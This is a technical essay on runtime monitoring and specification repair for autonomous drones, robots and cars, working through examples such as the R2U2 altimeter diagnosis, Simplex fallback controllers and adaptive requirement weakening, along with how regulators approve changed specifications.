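A drone that made an emergency landing after every such alarm would do so needlessly about five times out of six.

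With a second monitor that has the same error rates, both monitors give an alarm on about 90 of the 100 flights with the fault (0.95 × 0.95 × 100) and about 25 of the 9,900 healthy flights (0.05 × 0.05 × 9,900). When both give an alarm, the probability of a fault is 90 / (90 + 25), or about 78%.

This holds only if the monitors' errors are independent. If both read the same data link, one burst of corrupted packets can cause false alarms in both. If they always give the same result, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 16%.

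R2U2's network for the Swift's altimeters does a similar calculation. One measures air pressure and the other uses a laser to measure the distance to the ground. Before any evidence, the network gives the barometric altimeter a 90% chance of being healthy and the laser altimeter 70%. Under its assumptions, a healthy altimeter always shows correctly whether the aircraft is rising or falling, and a broken one is right half the time. A third signal, from the navigation unit, is right 70% of the time, wrong 10% and undecided 20%.

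Suppose the barometer and the navigation unit indicate a climb while the laser indicates a descent. The network compares two explanations:

1. If the aircraft is climbing, the barometer shows a climb with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The laser shows a descent only if it is broken, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The navigation unit shows a climb with probability 0.7. Multiplied together, these give 0.0998.
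2. If the aircraft is descending, the same three probabilities are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1, which give 0.0043.

The laser can be healthy only under the second explanation, with probability 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0035. Climbs and descents were equally likely beforehand, so the chance that the laser is healthy is 0.0035 / (0.0998 + 0.0043), or about 3%. The chance that the barometer is healthy is about 91%, almost unchanged. Rozier and Schumann show the network's estimates for a real Swift flight on which the laser altimeter failed.

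The network assumes, among other things, that working altimeters agree, which can be false over hills. The barometer measures height above sea level, while the laser measures height above the ground. If the aircraft climbs slowly over a slope that rises faster, the barometer reading rises and the laser reading falls. Both altimeters are working, but the network will diagnose a fault in the laser.

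### Use in flight and in hardware

Rozier and Schumann list nine applications of R2U2, including battery forecasts and the detection of false GPS signals. The applications cover aircraft from the Swift to a small octocopter, simulated aircraft, and small satellites and landers. The list doesn't give flying hours or false-alarm rates, and several entries are analyses of recorded data. NASA's tethered octocopter is a clearer example of an on-board rule changing what an aircraft did, because it landed after its voltage had stayed low for ten seconds.

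R2U2 faced its tightest size limit on Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. The robot's controller can't distinguish faulty readings from a position sensor in the knee from a strong force on the joint. When the sensor gives faulty readings, the robot freezes for safety and waits for an operator in Houston to find the cause. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues wanted a monitor that could distinguish the two cases. It had to fit into the unused part of a chip beside the knee, but even the smallest version of R2U2 was too big.

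Kempa and colleagues redesigned R2U2's algorithms and proved the new ones correct. The design lets engineers calculate in advance how much memory each formula needs. For R1, the monitor may have to hold a reading of *low* for 60 seconds until it has the verdict on the landing, so the queue for *low* needs 61 places. Identical parts of a formula now share one observer, which saves space. On Robonaut2 hardware lent by NASA, the monitor distinguished the knee faults in real time without false positives. The test covered one known problem on hardware on Earth, so it doesn't establish a false alarm rate for years of service. Kempa and colleagues say that another monitor, EgMon, produced many false positives when it checked logs from an autonomous research vehicle.

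Copilot is a NASA language and compiler for writing monitors that run on embedded computers. NASA can also generate Copilot monitors from requirements written in FRET. According to Rozier, Copilot monitors for airspeed sensors and for MAVLink, a message format for small drones, have flown on an Edge 540 aircraft.

In RTLola, a language from the CISPA research centre in Germany, engineers write a monitor as a set of equations over streams of data. They can define a new stream, such as the average voltage over the past ten seconds or the distance to a no-fly zone, and attach an alarm to it. This suits rules that depend on calculated quantities, which a temporal logic over true-or-false statements can't express unless a separate step first converts the quantities into such statements. Researchers have used RTLola on German Aerospace Center drones.

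### Lost, repeated and corrupted readings

All the calculations for R1 assumed that the monitor receives every reading once and in order. Ferguson and colleagues mention that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that gaps in drone telemetry have produced spurious readings, which made engineers adjust their monitors by hand. Their framework covers four kinds of disturbance, each of which could cause a monitor to give a wrong result if it checks R1 by counting readings instead of using a clock.

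| Disturbance | Possible effect on R1's monitor |
|---|---|
| Lost readings | 60 readings take longer than 60 seconds, so the alarm comes late. If the only reading of a brief touchdown is missing, the alarm is false |
| Repeated readings | 60 readings arrive in less than 60 seconds, so the alarm comes too early |
| Swapped readings | A landing one second after the deadline appears to be on time |
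| Corrupted readings | A false "landed" cancels a genuine warning |

Time stamps would fix the counting, but they can't restore a missing touchdown signal or correct a false one. Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software accepted a false touchdown signal.

Researchers studying noisy monitoring examine which formulas a given disturbance can't affect, and when a verdict is trustworthy despite it. G pad requires every reading to show a free pad, so it is immune to swapped or repeated readings. It isn't immune to loss, since a missing reading may have been the only one without a free pad. When readings may be missing, the absence of an alarm is therefore not trustworthy, but an alarm is, because at least one reading showed that no pad was free.

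Ferguson and colleagues introduce EDMon, a logic for stating and comparing such claims exactly. They use it to express three of the main definitions of monitorability and to prove known results about noise. EDMon is a theoretical tool, and engineers would still have to find out which disturbances occur on their own data links and how often.

### Monitors and language models

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes combining monitors with language models in three ways. First, a language model can translate requirements into formulas for the monitor, although this raises the difficulties already found in translation experiments. Second, the monitor can check the output of a language model that controls part of a machine. Third, in a newer proposal, a model trained on past recordings could predict what is likely to happen next, so that the monitor can warn of a violation before it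 occurs.

For R1, such a model might predict at second 110 that every nearby pad will soon be full. The monitor could then warn that a landing by second 160 is unlikely, when the logic alone would only give "unknown". Ferrando wants the monitor to discard unverifiable predictions and return to ordinary monitoring when the model is unreliable. This would protect the final verdict, which depends on what the drone does, but a plausible, mistaken prediction could still trigger a needless emergency landing before that verdict is reached.

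Ferrando presents this as a vision and reports no experiments. He lists speed among the open problems, since querying a language model may take too long for a moving car. Systems that only supervise a language model are more developed. He cites Pro2Guard, which represents an AI agent's behaviour as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and uses these to calculate the probability of an unsafe outcome.

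### What a silent monitor does not prove

A flight without an alarm is weak evidence that the drone is safe, even if the monitor works perfectly. The monitor checks only the written rules, during one flight under one set of conditions. For example, a monitor for R1 and R2 raises no alarm if the drone lands next to a child.

The monitor may also output nothing because it has stopped working or lost its data. One of Rozier and Schumann's paired observers outputs an answer at every step, so if the answers stop, something is wrong with the monitor or its connection.

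The faulty landing rule that Schumann and colleagues printed in 2013 appears again in Rozier and Schumann's 2017 overview, with the same *or* between its two cases. The 2017 version puts brackets around each case, which leaves no doubt that the formula can never be false, so a monitor checking it can never raise an alarm.

A monitor may report no violations of a correct rule only because the rule's condition never occurred. The drone's owner can check this if the monitor also logs how often each condition was true. If the log records no low battery in 500 flights, those flights are no evidence that the drone would land in time if its battery ran low.

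## Changing a specification after deployment

The drone's specification, A → (R1 ∧ R2), requires a timely landing on a free pad only if assumption A holds. A states that a pad comes free within 60 seconds of any low-battery reading. If every pad stays full for 80 seconds after such a reading, A is false for that flight, so the specification is true whatever the drone does. Even if the drone dropped into a crowd, a monitor for the whole formula would report no violation.

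Suppose also that the battery lasts 70 seconds after the warning, a descent takes up to 45 seconds, and there is an empty lawn below. Most people would want the drone to land on the lawn. To get there, it has to start descending by second 25, but no monitor can confirm that A has failed until second 60. So the drone has to act while a pad may still come free.

Engineers can prepare for this by giving the drone a simpler fallback controller, adding a program that corrects its commands, or letting the drone weaken a requirement.

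### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe state. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers safely and updating control software while a system runs. Engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

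For the drone, the rule could be to switch to the backup controller once the battery has been low for 15 seconds with no pad free. The backup controller then lands the drone on the nearest clear ground by second 60, which satisfies R1 but breaks R2. The engineers who wrote the backup controller therefore decided in advance which requirement the drone would give up.

An early switch also has a drawback, because the drone will land on the lawn even if a pad comes free at second 20. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary switches. The newer design extends this cooperation to perception and relies on different algorithms or sensors for the two sides. Two copies of the same learned component tend to fail together, and the backup can't help if both of the drone's controllers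 mistake a pond for a lawn.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such safeguards mostly check for immediate dangers like collisions. It proposes checking whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible, including whether the remaining budget is enough. This check could stop the drone from accepting a delivery that leaves too little charge to wait for a pad.

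### Correcting commands

A runtime enforcer sits between the controller and the machine and changes commands that would break a rule. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one for a car's cruise control. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front, and the researchers assume that its controller is faulty. They express the rule as a hybrid automaton, which is a set of driving modes. Each mode has equations for how speed and distance change, and limits on when the car may be in it.

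In their example, the controller sends a command every second, and the enforcer intervenes four times:

| Time | Controller's command | Enforcer's action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 s | Accelerate | Delays it to 1.29 s | The gap is still under 100 m |
| 5.22 s | None | Inserts "cruise" | The gap has fallen to 100 m |
| 9.00 s | Accelerate | Suppresses it | The gap is 79 m |
| 10.67 s | None | Inserts "decelerate" | The car is about to leave the limits for cruising |

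Both insertions come between the controller's commands. Earlier enforcers could edit commands only at fixed clock ticks, or could only delay them. The new enforcer averaged 4.67 milliseconds per event on an ordinary computer, which is negligible in a one-second cycle. However, the test was a simulation in which the car in front kept a constant 50 km/h, and the equations no longer describe the situation if that car brakes hard. The method also handles only safety properties.

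An enforcer can exist only if every permitted state has at least one action that leads to another permitted state. R1 and R2 fail this test when the pads are full, as the realizability game showed. The engineers could enforce R2 alone, but the enforcer would then block every landing until the battery died at second 70, and the drone would fall and end up on the ground without a free pad anyway. Enforcement helps when a controller breaks correct rules, but here the rules themselves are wrong.

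### Weakening a requirement by the smallest amount

A formula ϕ′ is weaker than ϕ if every trace that satisfies ϕ also satisfies ϕ′. Raising the limit in R1 from 60 to 80 seconds weakens it, and allowing the drone to land on clear ground as well weakens R2.

In 2009 Jon Whittle and his colleagues proposed RELAX, a requirements language with phrases such as "as early as possible" and "as close as possible to". Its users mark which requirements a system may relax under uncertainty and which it must always meet. Later methods calculate how far to relax a temporal formula.

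Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, do this in flight. One of their examples is a drone that carries a donated organ between hospitals when turbulence drains its battery. One feature of its software wants to land and another wants to fly on. For each requirement, the user states the original version and the weakest acceptable one:

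| Requirement | Original | Weakest allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Organ drone: start landing when the battery is low | Below 40% | Below 20% |
| Organ drone: fly fast enough to arrive on time | As stated | No weakening |
| Surveillance drone: distance from a pursuing drone | More than 10 | More than 2 |
| Surveillance drone: when within 20 of the map's edge, get back beyond | 20 | 2 |

The method measures weakening by robustness, the margin by which a signal meets or misses a formula. If a drone must stay above 5 metres and its height is 6, 3 and then 5.5 metres, its robustness is −2, from the worst reading. When two features conflict, the software works as follows:

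1. A model of the drone and its surroundings predicts the effect of possible actions, such as how fast the battery drains at a given speed.
2. An optimisation program searches for weakened requirements within the user's limits, together with actions that satisfy them.
3. It chooses the combination with the least total weakening, and the drone carries out the actions.
4. If no combination exists within the limits, the software follows one of the two features and ignores the other.

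Chu and colleagues simulated 25 random scenarios for each drone and ran each scenario four times, twice with weakening and twice with a fixed priority for one feature. Weakening gave better average robustness across the two requirements, although the average was still negative for the organ drone. Each fixed priority was best for the feature it put first. The comparison favours weakening because the test score is close to what the optimisation program is designed to improve. An average can also hide a serious failure, because extra speed can make up for a dangerously low battery.

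The smallest change to a formula may work badly in flight. Extending R1's limit from 60 to 80 seconds would formally resolve the delivery drone's conflict, since a pad comes free at second 80, but the battery dies at second 70. Chu's method could avoid this change if its model predicted the battery correctly and another requirement forbade running out of charge. It couldn't propose landing on the lawn, because it changes only numbers and time intervals and doesn't add conditions such as "or on clear ground".

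In *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026) calculate new time limits at the design stage instead. Suppose engineers model a drone that lands as soon as a pad is free, in a city where a pad always comes free within 80 seconds. A model checker finds a trace that violates R1, for example one where the drone lands at second 70. The algorithm extends the limit just enough to allow that trace and runs the checker again. In the next counterexample the drone lands at second 80, and the formula holds once the limit is extended to 80 seconds. Andrew and colleagues prove that the algorithm either finds the smallest extension that makes the formula hold or shows that none exists. The engineers can then compare the 80-second limit with the drone's battery life before it flies.

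In one test, a foraging robot had to return to its base within 3 time units. The algorithm found that no time limit would work, because the modelled robot could search for food forever. After the researchers added a battery that forced the robot to return, the algorithm found a workable limit of 20 units in four rounds.

Andrew and colleagues also examined 419 requirements from eight projects that used FRET. The method could weaken the time limits in 124 of them according to the paper's table, or 127 according to its text. It changes only one limit at a time, which the user must choose. One requirement, taken from a regulation, is that a lung ventilator must run for 120 minutes after a power failure. If a worn battery can guarantee only 90 minutes, the algorithm can calculate that lower limit, but the ventilator still violates the regulation.

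A weakened requirement should also return to full strength when conditions improve. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) uses the same method to weaken requirements and to restore them. If the requirement were never restored, a drone once allowed to land on a lawn might keep landing there even when pads were free.

### Repairing an assumption

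Engineers can also correct A itself. If pads in this city take up to 90 seconds to come free, the accurate assumption is

A′: G(low → F[0,90] pad).

Replacing A with the weaker assumption A′ gives a stronger specification, A′ → (R1 ∧ R2), because the drone now has to meet R1 and R2 in more situations. The new specification is also unrealizable, because every pad can stay full for 80 seconds. An old proof that the drone meets a guarantee still holds if the guarantee is weakened, but it may not hold if an assumption is weakened. Repair therefore often means weakening the assumption to fit what happened, then weakening a guarantee until the specification is realizable again.

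Researchers have automated the repair of GR(1) specifications, which are written in a restricted form of LTL that many synthesis tools use. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) allows the repair to change assumptions about the results of a robot's own skills, but not "hard" assumptions. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to help repair a robot's controller after a violation. Its full specifications include facts that a sensible repair wouldn't change, such as that one object can't be in two places at once.

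An automatic repair can remove more of a specification than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes an arbiter, a component that grants access to a shared bus. The specification assumed that the arbiter was always active, but the environment then switched it off. An existing repair method removed this assumption and one of the guarantees. Weakening the assumption to require only that the arbiter is active whenever it grants a request would have kept every guarantee.

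### Advice before a violation

A runtime consultant recommends actions before anything has gone wrong. *Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) compares it to a car's navigation system, which suggests a turn and recalculates if the driver ignores it. Engineers first choose a value function that scores complete runs of the system. At each step, the consultant recommends actions that can still lead to the best achievable score. Most of the computation happens in advance, and for almost all common value functions each recommendation takes constant time. Unlike an enforcer, a consultant also works for liveness properties, but the controller is free to ignore its recommendations.

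If the score is only whether a run satisfies R1 and R2, a consultant cannot help once either is violated, because every action then leads to the same score, "false". With a graded score, the consultant could still recommend landing on the lawn rather than on a road, but only if somebody has decided how to score each. Fisman and Sudit present theory and do not test it on a real system.

Ulus (2026), in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, proposes rules with separate parts for the past and the future. The monitor checks the first part against what has actually happened. If it holds, the monitor checks the second part against each future that the drone's planning software predicts, and rejects those that fail. For example:

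- Past: the battery has been low for the last 15 seconds and no pad has been free.
- Future: the drone is on clear ground within 45 seconds.

A planner choosing between landing on the lawn, circling, and flying to a distant pad would have to land on the lawn. The rule takes effect at second 15, long before it is certain that A has failed.

This may take a lot of computation. Ulus reports tens to hundreds of nanoseconds per observation for the existing software behind the monitor, but expects planners to generate thousands of futures with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking one rule against 5,000 futures of 300 states takes 0.15 seconds, too slow for a controller that decides ten times a second. Ulus mentions predictions of up to 30 seconds, which would not reach the end of a 45-second descent, so the engineers would have to write the rule for an intermediate point.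 The paper describes a design and has no experiment on an autonomous system. The monitor also can't detect a danger that the planner failed to predict.

### Loading a new formula into a monitor

If the specification changes, the monitor has to change too. On an FPGA such as R2U2's, this may mean rewriting thousands of small tables. Hebballi and colleagues' monitoring chip instead has a fixed circuit that reads its formula as a list of instructions. In a simulation of a small version, loading a new formula through the input pins took 41 clock cycles, or about 33 nanoseconds at the chip's estimated speed.

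A new formula can load quickly and still be wrong. The chip would accept a formula that can never be false as readily as it accepts R1, so engineers need to repeat the consistency checks before loading a new formula and control who may load it. A change in mid-flight can also discard a deadline that is already running. Suppose the battery goes low at second 100 and the drone loads a new copy of R1 at second 130. If the monitor starts afresh, its earliest deadline is second 190 instead of 160.

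### Relaxing the wrong requirement

The main objection to all automatic weakening is that a system allowed to relax its own requirements may relax the wrong one. The arbiter lost a guarantee for no reason, and a delivery drone that extends its own deadline may crash. A monitor that checks only the weakened rule may miss a failure that the original rule would reveal, so monitors should keep checking the original requirements as well.

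One way to handle conflicting requirements is to rank them in advance, as rulebooks do for traffic rules. Chu and colleagues object that a strict ranking abandons the lower requirement completely when a small concession from both might be enough. But their organ drone also has a ranking, because the user allowed no weakening of the delivery time, so the battery rule must be weakened if the two conflict.

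Fixed limits are a better safeguard when they are based on physics. If tests show that the drone always needs 15% of its charge to land, no optimisation program should be able to go below that figure. However, the limit is only as reliable as the tests, and a drone with a cold or ageing battery may need more charge. Limits can also leave the program with no solution, so someone must decide in advance what the drone does in that case.

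Human approval may be less safe than it sounds, because the drone's supervisor would have less than 25 seconds to understand the problem and respond. The people in Siu's experiment often approved faulty specifications even without that time pressure.

Approval is more useful before the flight. Let *clear* be true when the drone is over ground free of people and obstacles. Let *stuck* become true when the battery has been low for 15 seconds with no pad free, and stay true until somebody recovers the drone. The engineers can then replace R2 with

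R2′: G(landed → (pad ∨ (stuck ∧ clear))).

R1 does not change, because 15 seconds of waiting and 45 seconds of descent add up to 60. The engineers need to add an assumption that clear ground is within reach. They can then check the resulting specification for realizability and show it to the owner, the regulator and the person who mows the lawn. The drone then changes its behaviour in an emergency without changing its specification. This seems the best approach for foreseeable failures. Automatic weakening is for unforeseeable ones, where its results are also hardest to check in advance.

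### Keeping track of changes between missions

Engineers have time for a proper review between flights, but they first have to find everything a change affects. Suppose the company fits a new type of battery. The text of R1 stays the same, but 14.2 volts may no longer be the right threshold for *low*, and the assumption that the voltage shows a low battery within 12 seconds may be false. Software that compares the old and new formulas would find no difference. A useful record therefore has to link each English requirement to its formula, the definitions of its terms, its assumptions, and the proofs and monitors that depend on it, with a version number for each.

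Rozier asks how to store specifications so that engineers can search, analyse and reuse them throughout a system's life. She considers ordinary database tables a poor fit because following the connections between specifications means repeatedly joining tables. New versions of general engineering suites may also fail to open old files. She was investigating Neo4j, a graph database that stores items as nodes and their relationships as links.

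Her example is a graph of the monitoring rules for the Swift's magnetometer. It has separate node types for sensor signals, filters that turn signals into true or false, temporal formulas, and the parts of the Bayesian network that diagnose faults. Each link shows that one node takes another as input. In a similar graph for the drone, an engineer could start at the voltage sensor and follow the links to every formula and diagnosis that uses it.

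The published example has no nodes for English requirements or earlier versions, and Rozier lists pairing English with formulas as an open question. She had not yet evaluated the database in 2016, so it remains a plausible proposal.

### Approval of a changed specification

Aviation regulators classify changes to an approved design as minor or major. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or operation. For an aircraft with a certified design, changing 60 to 90 in R1 could well be major, because it affects how long the aircraft may fly on a failing battery. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires developers to trace requirements to code and tests, which helps them work out what to recheck.

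UN Regulation 156 requires car manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. They must assess whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval and, if necessary, get the approval extended or renewed before releasing the update. The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can order a recall if a defect appears later, so a company can generally change the rules a driverless car follows without asking that regulator first.

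These procedures suit updates with a date and a version number better than temporary changes, such as a drone relaxing a requirement for one minute in flight. DO-178C has a precedent in "user-modifiable software", which an airline may change without a new review if the changes stay within limits set during the original certification. Developers must also show that such changes can't interfere with the protected parts of the software. A regulator could treat automatic weakening the same way, by approving the range of permitted specifications together with the program that chooses among them. The company would then have to show that every specification in that range is acceptable, including the weakest.
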